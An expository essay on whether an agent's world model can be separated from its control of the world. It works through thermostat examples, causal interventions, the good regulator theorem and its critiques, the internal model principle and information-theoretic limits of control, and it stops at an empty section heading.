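# Inference and control as dual problems: whether an agent's model of the world can be separated from its effects on the world

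## The question and the terms it needs

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a boiler, a rocket or a chemical plant, toward a desired condition. Estimation theory is the study of how to work out a system's condition from noisy or incomplete measurements. Statisticians call this inference. An agent, in the loose sense used in both fields, is anything that receives observations and selects actions, such as a person or a thermostat. The question is how far an agent's model of the world, if it has one, can be separated from its effects on the world.

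### A room, a heater and a thermometer

A heating controller switches an electric heater on and off to keep a room near 20 degrees. Its only information about the room's temperature comes from a thermometer that hangs in a draught and is off by a degree or so. The controller therefore has to estimate the temperature, and whenever it acts on its estimate, it changes the temperature it has just estimated.

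*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) gives a simple version of this room. With the heater off, the temperature falls by 0.1 degrees per unit of time, taken here to be a minute. With the heater on, it rises by 0.5 degrees per minute, and the heater cannot stay on above 22 degrees. A room that starts at 20 degrees cools to 18 after twenty minutes if the heater stays off.

The *state* of a system consists of the facts about it at one moment that affect what happens next. For the heated room, the state is the room's temperature, plus the temperature of the heater's metal if the metal keeps giving off heat after the heater switches off. The colour of the walls is not part of the state because it doesn't affect what happens next. An *observation* is what the agent receives, here a thermometer reading, and an *action* is what the agent does, here turning the heater "on" or "off".

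A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent has observed, and any goal it is given, to an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes a policy's input to be the whole history of observations and actions. The history is useful for a common thermostat rule, which switches the heating on at 18 degrees, switches it off at 22, and repeats the last action in between. At 20 degrees, the heating can be on or off, depending on what happened earlier.

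*Transition probabilities*, written P(next state given state and action), describe the effects of each action. In the simple room, a minute of heating takes the temperature from 19 degrees to 19.5 with probability one. If people sometimes open a window, the same minute of heating can lead to several different temperatures, each with its own probability.

The term *world model* is harder to define. Zhu finds it applied to predictors of a system's dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions jointly. The narrow meaning is the useful one here: an approximation of the transition probabilities that is good enough to predict the results of actions. A *state estimate* describes only the current state. A controller might accurately estimate that a room is at 19 degrees but have no model of how the heater changes the temperature, or it might have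 an accurate model of the heater but no estimate of the room's temperature.

*Inference* means computing probabilities for what is unknown from what the agent has observed. The resulting probability distribution is the *posterior*. For a hidden state that changes over time, the computation has two steps, prediction and correction, which Zhu sets out in general form. If a room was at 19 degrees a minute ago and the heater was on, the agent might predict that it should now be at 19.5. If the thermometer then reads 20, the agent corrects its estimate to somewhere between 19.5 and 20, closer to whichever number is more reliable. The prediction step uses the action, so inference already includes some knowledge of control. An estimator that didn't know whether the heater was on would do worse.

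*Control* means choosing actions so that the state goes where somebody wants it. A *regulator* is a controller meant to keep an outcome steady or within bounds, like the heating controller. Control is *closed-loop* if the controller acts on observations of the state and *open-loop* if it doesn't, as with a timer that runs the heater from six to eight every morning whatever the weather.

### Conditioning and intervening

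Transition probabilities resemble ordinary conditional probabilities but differ from them in a way that a simple example with a match and a thermometer can show.

Suppose the room is equally likely to be warm or cold, and the thermometer reads correctly nine times in ten. Somebody walks in and sees the reading "warm". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the room is warm goes from 0.5 to 0.9. If she instead holds a lit match to the thermometer until it reads "warm", the probability stays at 0.5, because the match would produce that reading in a cold room too.

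To update on having seen an event is to *condition* on it. To work out what follows from making the event happen is to *intervene*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks an intervention with the word "do":

P(room warm | reading = warm) = 0.9

P(room warm | do(reading = warm)) = 0.5

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains the mechanics. A causal model has an equation for each variable that depends on others in the model, and the equation states how it depends on its immediate causes. For the thermometer, the equation is: reading = temperature + error. An intervention deletes the equation for one variable, puts a fixed value in its place and leaves every other equation alone. With the match, the equation becomes: reading = warm. The temperature no longer appears in it, so the reading now carries no information about the room. And since the reading never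 appeared among the causes of the room's temperature, the room does not warm up. (A real match does give off a little heat. That is why writers on causation ask for "surgical" interventions, which affect other things only through the variable they set.)

The same intervention can take several physical forms. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) uses nearly the same example and lists a lighter next to the thermometer, tape over the needle, and a new digital display without decimals as possible meanings of a single "do". An intervention can also be unintentional. In *To do or not to do*, Fadiga, Houzé and colleagues (2021) imagine a house that turns unexpectedly cold in winter although no component reports a fault. The owner has moved a lamp closer to the temperature sensor, and the lamp warms the sensor during the long evenings. The estimator keeps conditioning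 on a reading that no longer has its usual cause, so a good policy acts on a wrong estimate.

A more awkward problem arises when interventions depend on observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then sets a barometer's needle by hand to match it. The needle's setting still correlates with storms, though it does not cause them. A closed-loop controller is always in the same situation, because its actions depend on what it has observed.

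The simple room shows how misleading the resulting records can be. If the policy switches the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22, each cycle has 8 minutes of heating and 40 minutes of cooling. The temperature rises at a constant rate while the heater is on and falls at a constant rate while it is off. It therefore has the same distribution in both states, with an average of 20 degrees. A statistician comparing the heater and temperature columns would find no relation between them, even though the heater determines whether the temperature rises or falls.

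The remedy is to split the record by state. At 19 degrees, the temperature a minute later is 19.5 with the heater on and 18.9 with it off. Among records with the same starting temperature, conditioning on the heater and intervening on it give the same answer, because nothing else in this room influences both the switch and the next temperature. The two answers differ again if something outside the record influences both, such as an occupant who opens the window and turns up the heating at the same time. Strictly, a controller needs the transition probabilities P(next state | state, do(action)), which ordinary data supply only under conditions like those in the first case, where nothing else influences both the action and the next state.

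### Four questions that people run together

Can a competent controller lack a model of what its actions do? The thermostat controls the temperature with a rule that contains neither the 0.5 nor the 0.1, but the rule works only because the heater warms the room. If the thermostat were wired to an air conditioner, it would keep cooling a cold room, so the person who wrote the rule had at least the direction of the effect in mind. Zhu mentions that even a policy can be viewed as containing a model implicitly. The answer depends largely on whether "having" a model means storing the numbers or merely behaving in a way from which an outsider could work them out.

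Showing that inference and control are the same calculation would not show that they belong in one machine, because two separate machines can run the same calculation. Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, describe a line of research that solves estimation problems by expressing them as control problems. Where this is possible, a program for one problem will solve the other once someone relabels the inputs.

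Whether inference and control belong in one machine is a question about design. Suppose one firm sells a temperature estimator, another sells a box that uses the estimate to work the heater's switch, and the two firms never speak. The pair might not perform as well as a single design could. If the thermometer hangs above the heater and becomes erratic when the heater is on, then heating uses electricity and also makes the estimate less accurate, and the second firm's box can't account for that loss of accuracy. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, gives everyday examples of actions that change how much the agent can learn, such as walking closer to a sign to read it or switching on a light before searching a room.

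The controller is a physical part of the world it models, which the discussion so far has ignored. The literature calls such an agent an *embedded agent*. The controller's circuit board gives off a few watts of heat about 10 centimetres from its own thermometer. If it displays a forecast of 16 degrees by midnight, someone who reads it may light a fire, which would make the forecast wrong. Can an embedded agent keep its model from affecting what it models?

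The answers can vary independently. A controller might need a world model even if the two firms can divide the work cleanly. An exact translation between inference and control might exist in theory even for a machine whose waste heat distorts its readings.

### Three meanings of "dual"

The literature on these questions uses three similar words for unrelated ideas, sometimes within a page of each other.

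*Duality* is an exact translation between two problems, so that solving one also solves the other. *Duality for nonlinear filtering* (2022) describes it as a single problem viewed in two ways. The phrase "inference and control as dual problems" uses this meaning, which bears on whether inference and control are the same calculation. The best-known example is the principle of duality that the engineer Rudolf Kalman stated around 1960.

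Alexander Feldbaum coined the term *dual control* in 1960–61 for control in which an action both moves the state and yields information about it. "Dual" refers to these two effects. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that machine learning researchers call the same idea Bayesian reinforcement learning, and that "dual control" has come to include methods that only approximate Feldbaum's ideal. Dual control bears on whether inference and control can be designed separately. It is unrelated to Kalman's duality, although both date from the same time.

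*Dualism* concerns whether an agent is outside its environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), call an agent "dualistic" if it exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed channels. Their example is Alexei, a video game player who sees the screen, presses the buttons, and never has to consider himself as an object in the game. A heating controller in a textbook is also dualistic in this sense, but a real one mounted on a wall is part of the environment it controls.

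The three are compatible. A dualistic agent can practise dual control on a problem that has a dual.

### A system for later use

An on/off switch is good for intuition and clumsy in algebra. Control theorists usually work instead with a heater that can deliver any amount of warmth, or of cold. Let s be the number of degrees by which the room differs from its target, a the number of degrees that the heater adds in the next hour, and o the thermometer's report of s. Then

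next state: s′ = s + a + w

observation: o = s + v

where w stands for draughts, sunshine and visitors, and v for the error of the thermometer. Both are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) with mean zero and variance 1, and both are independent of each other and from hour to hour. Zhu gives the general form, in which matrices multiply the state and the action. Corva uses the one-dimensional case with every coefficient equal to 1, as here. A coefficient slightly below 1 on s would represent heat passing through the walls if the air outside happened to be at the target temperature. With colder air outside, the equation would also need a constant negative term, because the room would lose heat even at its target.

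As an example of one hour of inference, suppose the controller estimates that the room is 3 degrees too cold, with variance 1, and chooses a = 3. The predicted deviation is −3 + 3 = 0. The predicted variance is 1 + 1 = 2, because an hour of draughts adds to the old uncertainty. The thermometer then reads o = 1.5. The weight given to this reading, called the Kalman gain, is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted variance and the thermometer's variance, 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The new estimate is 0 + (2/3)(1.5 − 0) = 1 degree too warm, and the new variance is (1 − 2/3) × 2 = 2/3.

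Control also needs a cost function. The usual one is a weighted sum of s² for discomfort and a² for effort in each period, and the goal is to find the policy with the lowest expected total. Textbooks often use Q and R both for these weights and for the variances of w and v. If the thermometer were perfect and effort carried no penalty, the controller could set a = −s every hour, leaving only the latest disturbance. When effort is penalized, the controller has to trade comfort against effort, and with a noisy thermometer it has to do so without observing s exactly.

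## Whether good control requires a model

The on/off thermostat works although it contains no figure for the heater's power. A theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) seems to rule this out. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, they set out to prove that a regulator has to model whatever it regulates, so engineers could no longer treat building a model as optional. They expected the theorem to apply in biology too. A brain regulates its owner's survival, so it would have to model its surroundings.

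### What Conant and Ashby proved

The proof uses three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's output, and Z is the outcome, which depends on S and R by a fixed rule. At an airport, S covers the positions of the aircraft and the fuel in their tanks, R is what the control tower does, and Z is what then happens, good or bad. S takes each of its values with a known probability. In the proof, a regulator is a table of the probabilities P(R given S).

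Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome Z as small as possible. *Entropy*, H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z), measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and about 1.58 if three outcomes are equally likely. This criterion rewards only steadiness, so a regulator that holds a room at exactly 45 degrees scores as well as one that holds it at 20.

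Suppose that S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, that R can take the same three values, and that Z is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. A regulator that always outputs 0 leaves Z equal to S, so Z has an entropy of 1.58 bits. A regulator that outputs 0 when S is 0, 2 when S is 1, and 1 when S is 2 keeps Z at 0, so the entropy is 0. Keeping Z constant requires a different R for each value of S, so anyone who sees R can work out S, which fits the paper's title well.

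The proof rests on the lemma that, for any given value of S, an optimal regulator never mixes outputs that lead to different outcomes. If the good regulator instead tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1 whenever S is 0, Z is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. Weighting the coin toward output 0 makes the more likely outcome even more likely and lowers the entropy, which reaches 0 when the coin always gives 0. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, so a regulator that mixes outcomes for a given value of S can't be optimal.

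Under the lemma, a regulator can still choose at random between outputs that have the same result. If R could also be 5, which leaves the same remainder as 2, the regulator could choose between 2 and 5 by coin toss and still be optimal. Conant and Ashby call this unnecessary complexity and remove it by using only one of the two outputs. Each value of S then has exactly one output, R = h(S) for some function h. Their theorem is that the output of the simplest optimal regulator is a function of the system's state. They concede that other optimal regulators are not models, though these are all needlessly complex, so the "every" in the paper's title is too strong.

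If Z instead equals R, S has no influence on the outcome, and the best regulator outputs the same value every time, say 0. A constant is a function of S (it gives 0 for each value of S), so this regulator satisfies the theorem. It is therefore a "model" of the system by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it carries no information about the system.

### The objections of Baez and Wentworth

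Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit two blog posts with pointing out the gap between the original paper's title and its proof, one by the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and one by Wentworth. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the original's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper.

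His more damaging complaint is that the proof assumes the regulator observes the state directly. Conant and Ashby begin with a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant and has to allow for the bird's angle, the wind and the light. They then describe the regulator by P(R given S), so its output R responds directly to the state S. A controller with a noisy thermometer has only a reading that depends on S. Inference is the task of estimating S from that reading.

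Wentworth also finds the theorem's notion of a model nearly empty. If the regulator copies S to its output, R is a function of S, so the copying device counts as a model however complicated the system is. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) is similarly critical, saying that the idea has inspired many people but that the theorem depends on premises that real settings are highly unlikely to meet.

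Part of the problem is easy to fix. Let X be what the regulator observes. If X determines S exactly, Conant and Ashby's argument holds, and R depends on X only through S. For cases where X leaves S uncertain, Wentworth has the regulator maximize *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average score of the outcomes, instead of minimizing entropy. Two observations that lead to the same posterior over S then result in the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way, which makes its output a function of the posterior.

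He is unsure whether this holds for minimum entropy, and the remainder example suggests why that case might be harder. The regulator in that example can aim at 0, 1 or 2 equally well, as long as it aims at the same number for every value of S. Its best response to one observation therefore depends on its responses to the others, whereas a regulator maximizing expected utility can choose its response to each observation separately.

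Even the repaired version only shows that the best regulator behaves as if it computed a posterior. A lookup table from X to R that contains no posterior would behave the same way.

### A memory that has to hold the posterior

Wentworth's main result gives conditions under which the posterior has to be physically present. The regulator receives data X, keeps a memory M of it, and acts only after receiving more data Y. Memory takes resources, so M should hold as little information as possible without making any decision worse.

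For example, let S be whether it will freeze tonight. In the afternoon, a heating controller receives weather data X, from which it could compute p, the probability of frost. In the evening, it learns Y, the cost of running the heater all night, written as a fraction c of the cost of the damage frost would do to the pipes. Running the heater costs c and leaving it off costs p on average, so the controller should run it if p is greater than c.

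If the cost is always 0.5, the controller needs only one bit of memory, which records whether p was above or below 0.5. It can store an afternoon with p = 0.6 and an afternoon with p = 0.9 in the same way. If the cost might turn out to be 0.7, it has to store them differently, because at that cost it should heat on the second afternoon but not on the first. If the cost can be any fraction between 0 and 1, the memory has to distinguish every value of p, because some possible cost lies between any two of them.

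The memory M must also be as small as possible. Suppose that a clear sky on Monday and a north wind on Tuesday both give p = 0.6. The same action is then best on both afternoons for every value of the cost, so recording the difference would take unnecessary memory. M therefore has exactly one value for each value of p, which means that the controller stores the posterior, whether as a percentage or as odds.

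In Wentworth's general version, Y chooses which "game" the regulator will play, and the games must be varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, the best action differs in at least one game. Richens and colleagues use a comparable variety of goals to recover a model from an agent's choices. Wentworth's proof assumes that the optimal policy is unique, mainly for convenience, and he sketches how to remove the assumption.

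The conclusion depends heavily on these conditions. If memory were not limited, the controller could keep the raw weather data and do the calculation in the evening. If slightly imperfect decisions were acceptable, it could store p rounded to the nearest tenth. This cuts the memory to eleven values and never raises the expected loss by more than 0.05 of the frost damage.

A posterior probability of frost is a state estimate. The fact that the heater protects the pipes concerns the effects of an action, and it is part of the rule that combines M with Y. M would include a world model only if the unknown state included something like the heater's power. Wentworth's theorem is therefore about remembering evidence, and it leaves open whether a competent controller must represent what its actions do.

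### The internal model principle

The control theorists B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham reached a related conclusion by another route in the mid-1970s, when they published the *internal model principle*. It concerns regulators that bring an error to zero and keep it there even if the engineer has the parameters slightly wrong.

Take the room from the first section without the noise, and suppose that sunshine adds 2 degrees an hour:

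s′ = s + a + 2

where, as before, s is the deviation from the target and a the heater's contribution. With the rule a = −0.5s, a room that starts on target goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and settles at 4 degrees too warm. At that point the controller removes 2 degrees an hour and the sunshine puts them back. Reacting more strongly helps only up to a point. With a = −s the room settles at 2. With a = −1.9s it settles just above 1, after swinging wildly, and from a = −2s onward it doesn't settle at all. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, describes the classical engineers' version of this problem: feedback alone can shrink the error, but only at the price of a very strong reaction.

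Now suppose the controller keeps a running sum q of past deviations and uses a = −0.5s − 0.1q. The room warms to 3.3 degrees above target by the third hour, falls to about 0.5 above by the tenth, dips slightly below target and settles at 0. The sum keeps changing until the deviation settles at 0, which happens when q is 20. The controller then removes 0.1 × 20 = 2, exactly what the sunshine adds.

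An engineer who knew about the sunshine could have written the 2 into the rule instead. That works only as long as the numbers are right:

| Rule | Final deviation, sunshine 2 | Sunshine 3 | Sunshine 2, heater at 80% of its rated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = −0.5s | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| a = −0.5s − 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a = −0.5s − 0.1q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The running sum is the "integral" part of the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller. Wonham gives it as the familiar example of an internal model, as do Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*. Bin and colleagues also quote an early statement of the general claim. According to that statement, zero error despite changes in the plant (the thing under control, here the room and heater) requires feeding back the error and including, in the feedback path, "a suitably reduplicated model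 of the dynamic structure" of the outside signals.

Constant sunshine and the controller's running sum have the same dynamic structure because sunshine keeps its value from one hour to the next, and so does the sum once the deviation is 0. Sunshine that rose and fell over the day would have a different structure, and a running sum would leave some of the swing uncorrected. To correct the rest, the controller would need a component that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

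With the weak heater, the sum settles at 25, which is the value needed to cancel the sunshine but doesn't measure it correctly. The sum also doesn't record what the heater does. The designer used that knowledge to choose the minus signs and the values 0.5 and 0.1. The internal model principle requires a model of the disturbance, which is less than a world model.

This is in some tension with Conant and Ashby, who thought little of regulators that respond to errors. They argue that regulation by error can never remove all variation in the outcome. In their example, a cow's brain raises heat production only after its blood has cooled, whereas the nerves in its skin detect cold air before the blood temperature drops. The example above shows how the two claims are compatible. The controller makes errors for the first dozen hours and adds them to its sum. The error then reaches zero because the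 sunshine never changes again. Some error would remain if the controller faced draughts that differed unpredictably from hour to hour.

### The assumptions behind the principle

According to Bin and colleagues, the control theorist Eduardo Sontag thinks the internal model principle is best seen as a template for many theorems, each with its own technical setting. Wonham's short 2018 account uses one of the most general settings, with sets of states and rules for moving between them. He asserts that perfect regulation together with error feedback implies an internal model. He also asserts that perfect regulation that survives changes in the parameters implies both error feedback and an internal model.

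"Error feedback" here means that outside signals drive the controller only while the system is off target. When the system is on target, the controller's next state depends only on its current state. If the controller can keep cancelling a changing disturbance without outside information, its internal steps must correspond to the steps of the disturbance.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions in this line of work. The first is that the world divides into an environment, a plant and a controller, and that the controller does not affect the environment. The second is that the whole system eventually enters the target states and stays there, whatever state it starts in. The third is that the controller then runs open-loop, as in Wonham's version. The fourth is that, after everything has settled, each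 state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues call the open-loop assumption quite strong, and noise is enough to violate it. If the target is a band around 20 degrees and random draughts keep pushing the temperature toward the edge, the controller has to keep responding to the thermometer. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the noisy room from the first section. They also find the last assumption hard to motivate. Without it, they can still prove that the controller models the whole settled system, which includes the controller. Adding the assumption gives the usual conclusion that the controller models the environment.

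A model in their sense is a map, possibly many to one, from the states of the modelled system onto the states of the controller. Moving the system forward and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then moving the controller forward. In the sunny room, the map sends sunshine of 2 to a sum of 20 and sunshine of 3 to a sum of 30. How much detail the controller "models" depends partly on which states of the world we count as distinct. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* points out that one of Wonham's conditions, detectability, amounts to merging any two states of the world that never make a difference to the controller. Once those states are merged, it is less surprising that the controller distinguishes all the states that remain.

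Baltieri and colleagues also connect this kind of model to inference. Each controller state corresponds to a set of possible states of the modelled system, and that set can serve as a belief. These beliefs update as Bayesian ones would, except that they don't assign probabilities to the possible states. Observations also never affect them, so the inference consists only of prediction.

### Capable behaviour without a model

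Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour by building and simulating simple agents, had meanwhile collected apparent counterexamples. Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles with two light sensors at the front, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. The sensor nearer a lamp drives the opposite wheel faster, so the vehicle turns toward the lamp and reaches it without a map or any estimate of the lamp's position. Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks concluded from robots built out of layered reflexes that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look again instead of remembering.

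This objection succeeds against Conant and Ashby's title but mostly misses Wentworth's theorem, because the vehicle gets its information when it has to steer and doesn't need to store any. If a wall blocked the lamp for ten seconds, the vehicle would need either luck or a memory to stay on course. As with the thermostat, somebody also chose the vehicle's wiring. If each sensor instead drove the motor on its own side, the vehicle would turn away from the lamp.

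Virgo and colleagues accept the counterexamples and try to prove a theorem that covers them. Their set-up is deterministic and runs in discrete steps. At each step, the agent's internal state determines its action. The action and the environment's state together determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The reading and the agent's current state then determine the agent's next state.

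An observer specifies a *good set*, the combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the combinations in which the room is between 17 and 23 degrees. For an animal, the good set might instead concern its own body temperature. A system can start in the good set and later leave it. For example, a room at 17.05 degrees with the heater off can cool to 16.95 degrees within a minute. The definition of a good regulator therefore requires a *regulating set*, a non-empty collection of combinations that lies inside the good set and is *forward-closed*, meaning that a system that starts in it never leaves.

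The thermostat that switches on at 18 degrees and off at 22 has a regulating set. Its only internal state is whether the heater is on or off. The room gains 0.5 degrees a minute when the heater is on and loses 0.1 when it is off, and the thermometer is exact. The regulating set consists of "on" with any temperature from 17.9 to 22, and "off" with any temperature from 18 to 22.5. Heating from anywhere in the first range raises the room to at most 22.5 degrees before the thermostat switches off. Cooling from anywhere in the second lowers the room to no less than 17.9 before the thermostat switches on.

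Virgo and colleagues read the same set as a list of beliefs. Their *belief map* assigns to each agent state the environment states that occur with it in the regulating set. The thermostat "believes" that the room is between 17.9 and 22 degrees when it is on, and between 18 and 22.5 when it is off. A second map, which serves as the agent's goal, assigns to each agent state the environment states that the good set allows, here 17 to 23 degrees in both cases.

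Beliefs must update sensibly to count as beliefs. Someone who knows only that the room is between 17.9 and 22 degrees and that the heater is on can infer a minute later that the room is between 18.4 and 22.5. If the thermometer then reads 20, she knows that the room is at 20. The thermostat stays on, so its assigned belief is again "17.9 to 22", which is vaguer than hers but consistent with it. The definition permits this sort of forgetting because the new belief must include everything that is still possible but may include more.

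By the theorem, an agent is a good regulator of an environment, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the corresponding beliefs update consistently with that environment's laws, always lie within the goal, and are non-empty for at least one agent state. If the thermostat's "on" setting ran an air conditioner, the temperature would fall in both states and leave the good set, so there would be no regulating set and no beliefs that meet these conditions.

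The proof is short because the belief map is the regulating set in another notation, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. "Forward-closed" and "updates consistently" are the same condition. This makes the theorem very general but limits what anyone can conclude from it. The model it attributes to the thermostat includes the 0.5 and the 0.1, but those figures come from the observer's description of the room and would not be found inside the thermostat.

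The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has one internal state, so its belief is the entire regulating set and never changes: the door is in some acceptable position and will stay in one. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial. Their example at the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would follow what she actually knows. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop. Its two beliefs overlap almost completely, so an observer learns very little about the temperature from whether it is on or off. Virgo and colleagues reconcile Braitenberg's vehicles with the claim that every good regulator has a model by placing them somewhere between these extremes. They explicitly reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

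Their model also depends partly on the observer who attributes it. The observer has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is supposed to achieve, and which regulating set describes how it does so. Different choices give different beliefs for the same machinery. The machinery limits which choices work, and for the air-conditioned room none do, but it doesn't determine a unique choice. Virgo and colleagues suggest that studying every possible division and goal at once, or scoring the choices numerically, might remove the need for an observer.

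The proof covers only deterministic systems, and according to the paper, extending it to random ones is not obvious. The paper also gives no measure of how trivial a model is, so the theorem does not distinguish a doorstop's model from a detective's.

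## How much a controller must know about the state

Virgo and colleagues attribute a model to both a doorstop and a detective, but have no scale for comparing the two models. One way to get a scale is to count bits. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd asked how many bits a controller must learn about the current state to make the next state less uncertain.

A fair coin under a cup has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "heads" will usually be right. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

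I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here H(S | A) is the average entropy of S that remains for someone who knows A. If a friend looks under the cup and truthfully reports how the fair coin landed, her report and the coin share 1 bit. If she gets it wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so they share 0.53 bits. If she reports without looking, they share 0 bits.

Now let S be the state before the controller acts, A its action and S′ the state afterwards. The controller removes ΔH = H(S) − H(S′) bits of entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

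ΔH (closed-loop) ≤ max ΔH (open-loop) + I(S; A)

The first term on the right is the most entropy that a blind controller, one whose action is independent of the state, could remove with the same set of actions. As in the Conant–Ashby theorem, the measure captures only steadiness. Touchette and Lloyd concede that control requires more, but argue that a controller must be able to limit the system's entropy.

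### Leave or flip

In one example, the state is 0 or 1 with equal odds. The action "leave" keeps the state as it is, and "flip" turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the state's entropy, so the open-loop term is 0. If it always leaves the state alone or always flips it, the odds stay equal. Choosing between the two actions at random doesn't help either, and it raises the entropy when the starting odds are uneven. A state that is 0 nine times in ten has 0.47 bits of entropy, and flipping it on the toss of a fair coin raises that to 1 bit.

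With a perfect sensor, the controller can flip the state when it reads 1 and leave it alone when it reads 0. The state always ends at 0, so the controller removes 1 bit of entropy, and its action shares 1 bit of information with the initial state. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), also work out the case of a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the state ends at 0 with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between its action and the initial state, so it meets the bound. A sensor that is always wrong works as well as a perfect one, because the state then always ends at 1.

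The bound does not guarantee that information will be useful. Suppose the state is 0 nine times in ten and the sensor is still wrong 10% of the time. A reading of 1 then makes the two states equally likely, so flipping the state is no better than leaving it alone. A controller that follows the sensor has 0.21 bits of information about the state but removes no entropy.

A third action, "reset to 0", sends both states to 0. A controller that always resets removes the whole bit without observing anything. Leaving and flipping need information because neither merges two states into one, a point Touchette and Lloyd make in general terms. A hand brake, one of their examples of an open-loop device, stops a car whatever its speed.

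The reset action also raises the open-loop term to 1 bit for every other controller that has the button, even one that never presses it and instead holds the state at 0 by looking and flipping. The bound then no longer implies that this controller is looking. The same would be true if the button reset the state to 1 and the goal were 0, because a blind action that always produces the wrong state still removes all the entropy.

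### Why the bound holds

The proof sorts the occasions on which the controller acts by the action it chose. Take all the occasions on which it chose a particular action a. The state on those occasions has the posterior distribution P(s | a), with entropy H(S | a). Since the action is the same every time, the controller is doing what a blind controller would do if it always chose a and the state started out with that distribution. It therefore can't remove more than the open-loop maximum:

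H(S′ | a) ≥ H(S | a) − max ΔH (open-loop)

Averaging over the actions gives the same inequality with A in place of a. Knowing which action the controller took can't increase uncertainty about the result on average, so H(S′) ≥ H(S′ | A). Subtracting from H(S) then gives the bound, because H(S) − H(S | A) is the mutual information between S and A.

The blind controller in this argument starts from the posterior, which can differ greatly from the distribution the real controller started with. The open-loop maximum therefore has to range over every possible starting distribution. The 2004 paper states this explicitly, but the 2000 letter does not.

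This greatly changes what the bound means. Suppose a marble lies in a groove at one of four equally likely marks, two to the left of a hole and two to the right, so its position has 2 bits of entropy. The controller can sweep either the left side or the right side into the hole. A blind sweep of the left side catches the marble half the time and leaves 1.5 bits, so it removes 0.5. A controller that first learns which side the marble is on, which is 1 bit of information, always gets it into the hole and removes all 2 bits, 1.5 more than the blind sweep.

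The bound still holds because its open-loop term is larger than 0.5. If the marble were equally likely to be at either left-hand mark or already in the hole, a blind sweep of the left side would remove log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The bound is therefore 2.58 bits. Touchette and Lloyd summarize their result as one bit of information giving at most one bit of improvement over open-loop control. This is true only if the open-loop controller is given the starting distribution from which it can remove the most bits.

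Controllers can also fall short of the bound by using their information badly. Suppose a room's deviation from its target has mean 0 and variance 2, and the thermometer's error has variance 1. The reading carries ½ log₂ 3 = 0.79 bits about the deviation. A controller that subtracts the raw reading from the deviation leaves only the thermometer's error, so the variance falls from 2 to 1 and the controller removes only 0.5 bits. Touchette and Lloyd find that the controller meets the bound in this case if it first multiplies the reading by 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. The remaining variance is then 2/3, and the controller removes the full 0.79 bits. The factor of 2/3 is the Kalman gain, which turns the reading into the best estimate of the deviation.

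### Actions that spread the state, and repeated actions

Controllers need the most information when every available action adds entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a chaotic system, in which small differences between states grow at every step. If a particle's position is uncertain within a centimetre and every action doubles that uncertainty, a blind controller loses one bit of information about the position per step. To keep the uncertainty at one centimetre, the controller has to learn which half of the centimetre the particle is in before each action stretches that half back to a whole centimetre. More generally, if even the action that adds the least uncertainty adds λ bits per step, the controller needs at least λ bits of new information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

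The bound covers a single action and doesn't extend neatly to a sequence of them. The multi-step version adds up the mutual information from each step, and *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls it very weak. It guarantees only that some strategy satisfies the inequality, because it ignores the connection between earlier measurements and the current action. The sum also counts redundant information more than once. If a controller reads an accurate thermometer twice within a second, the second reading is as informative as the first on its own, but it adds almost nothing new. Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, therefore count only the information about the state that each new action carries beyond what earlier actions carried.

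### From behaviour to knowledge

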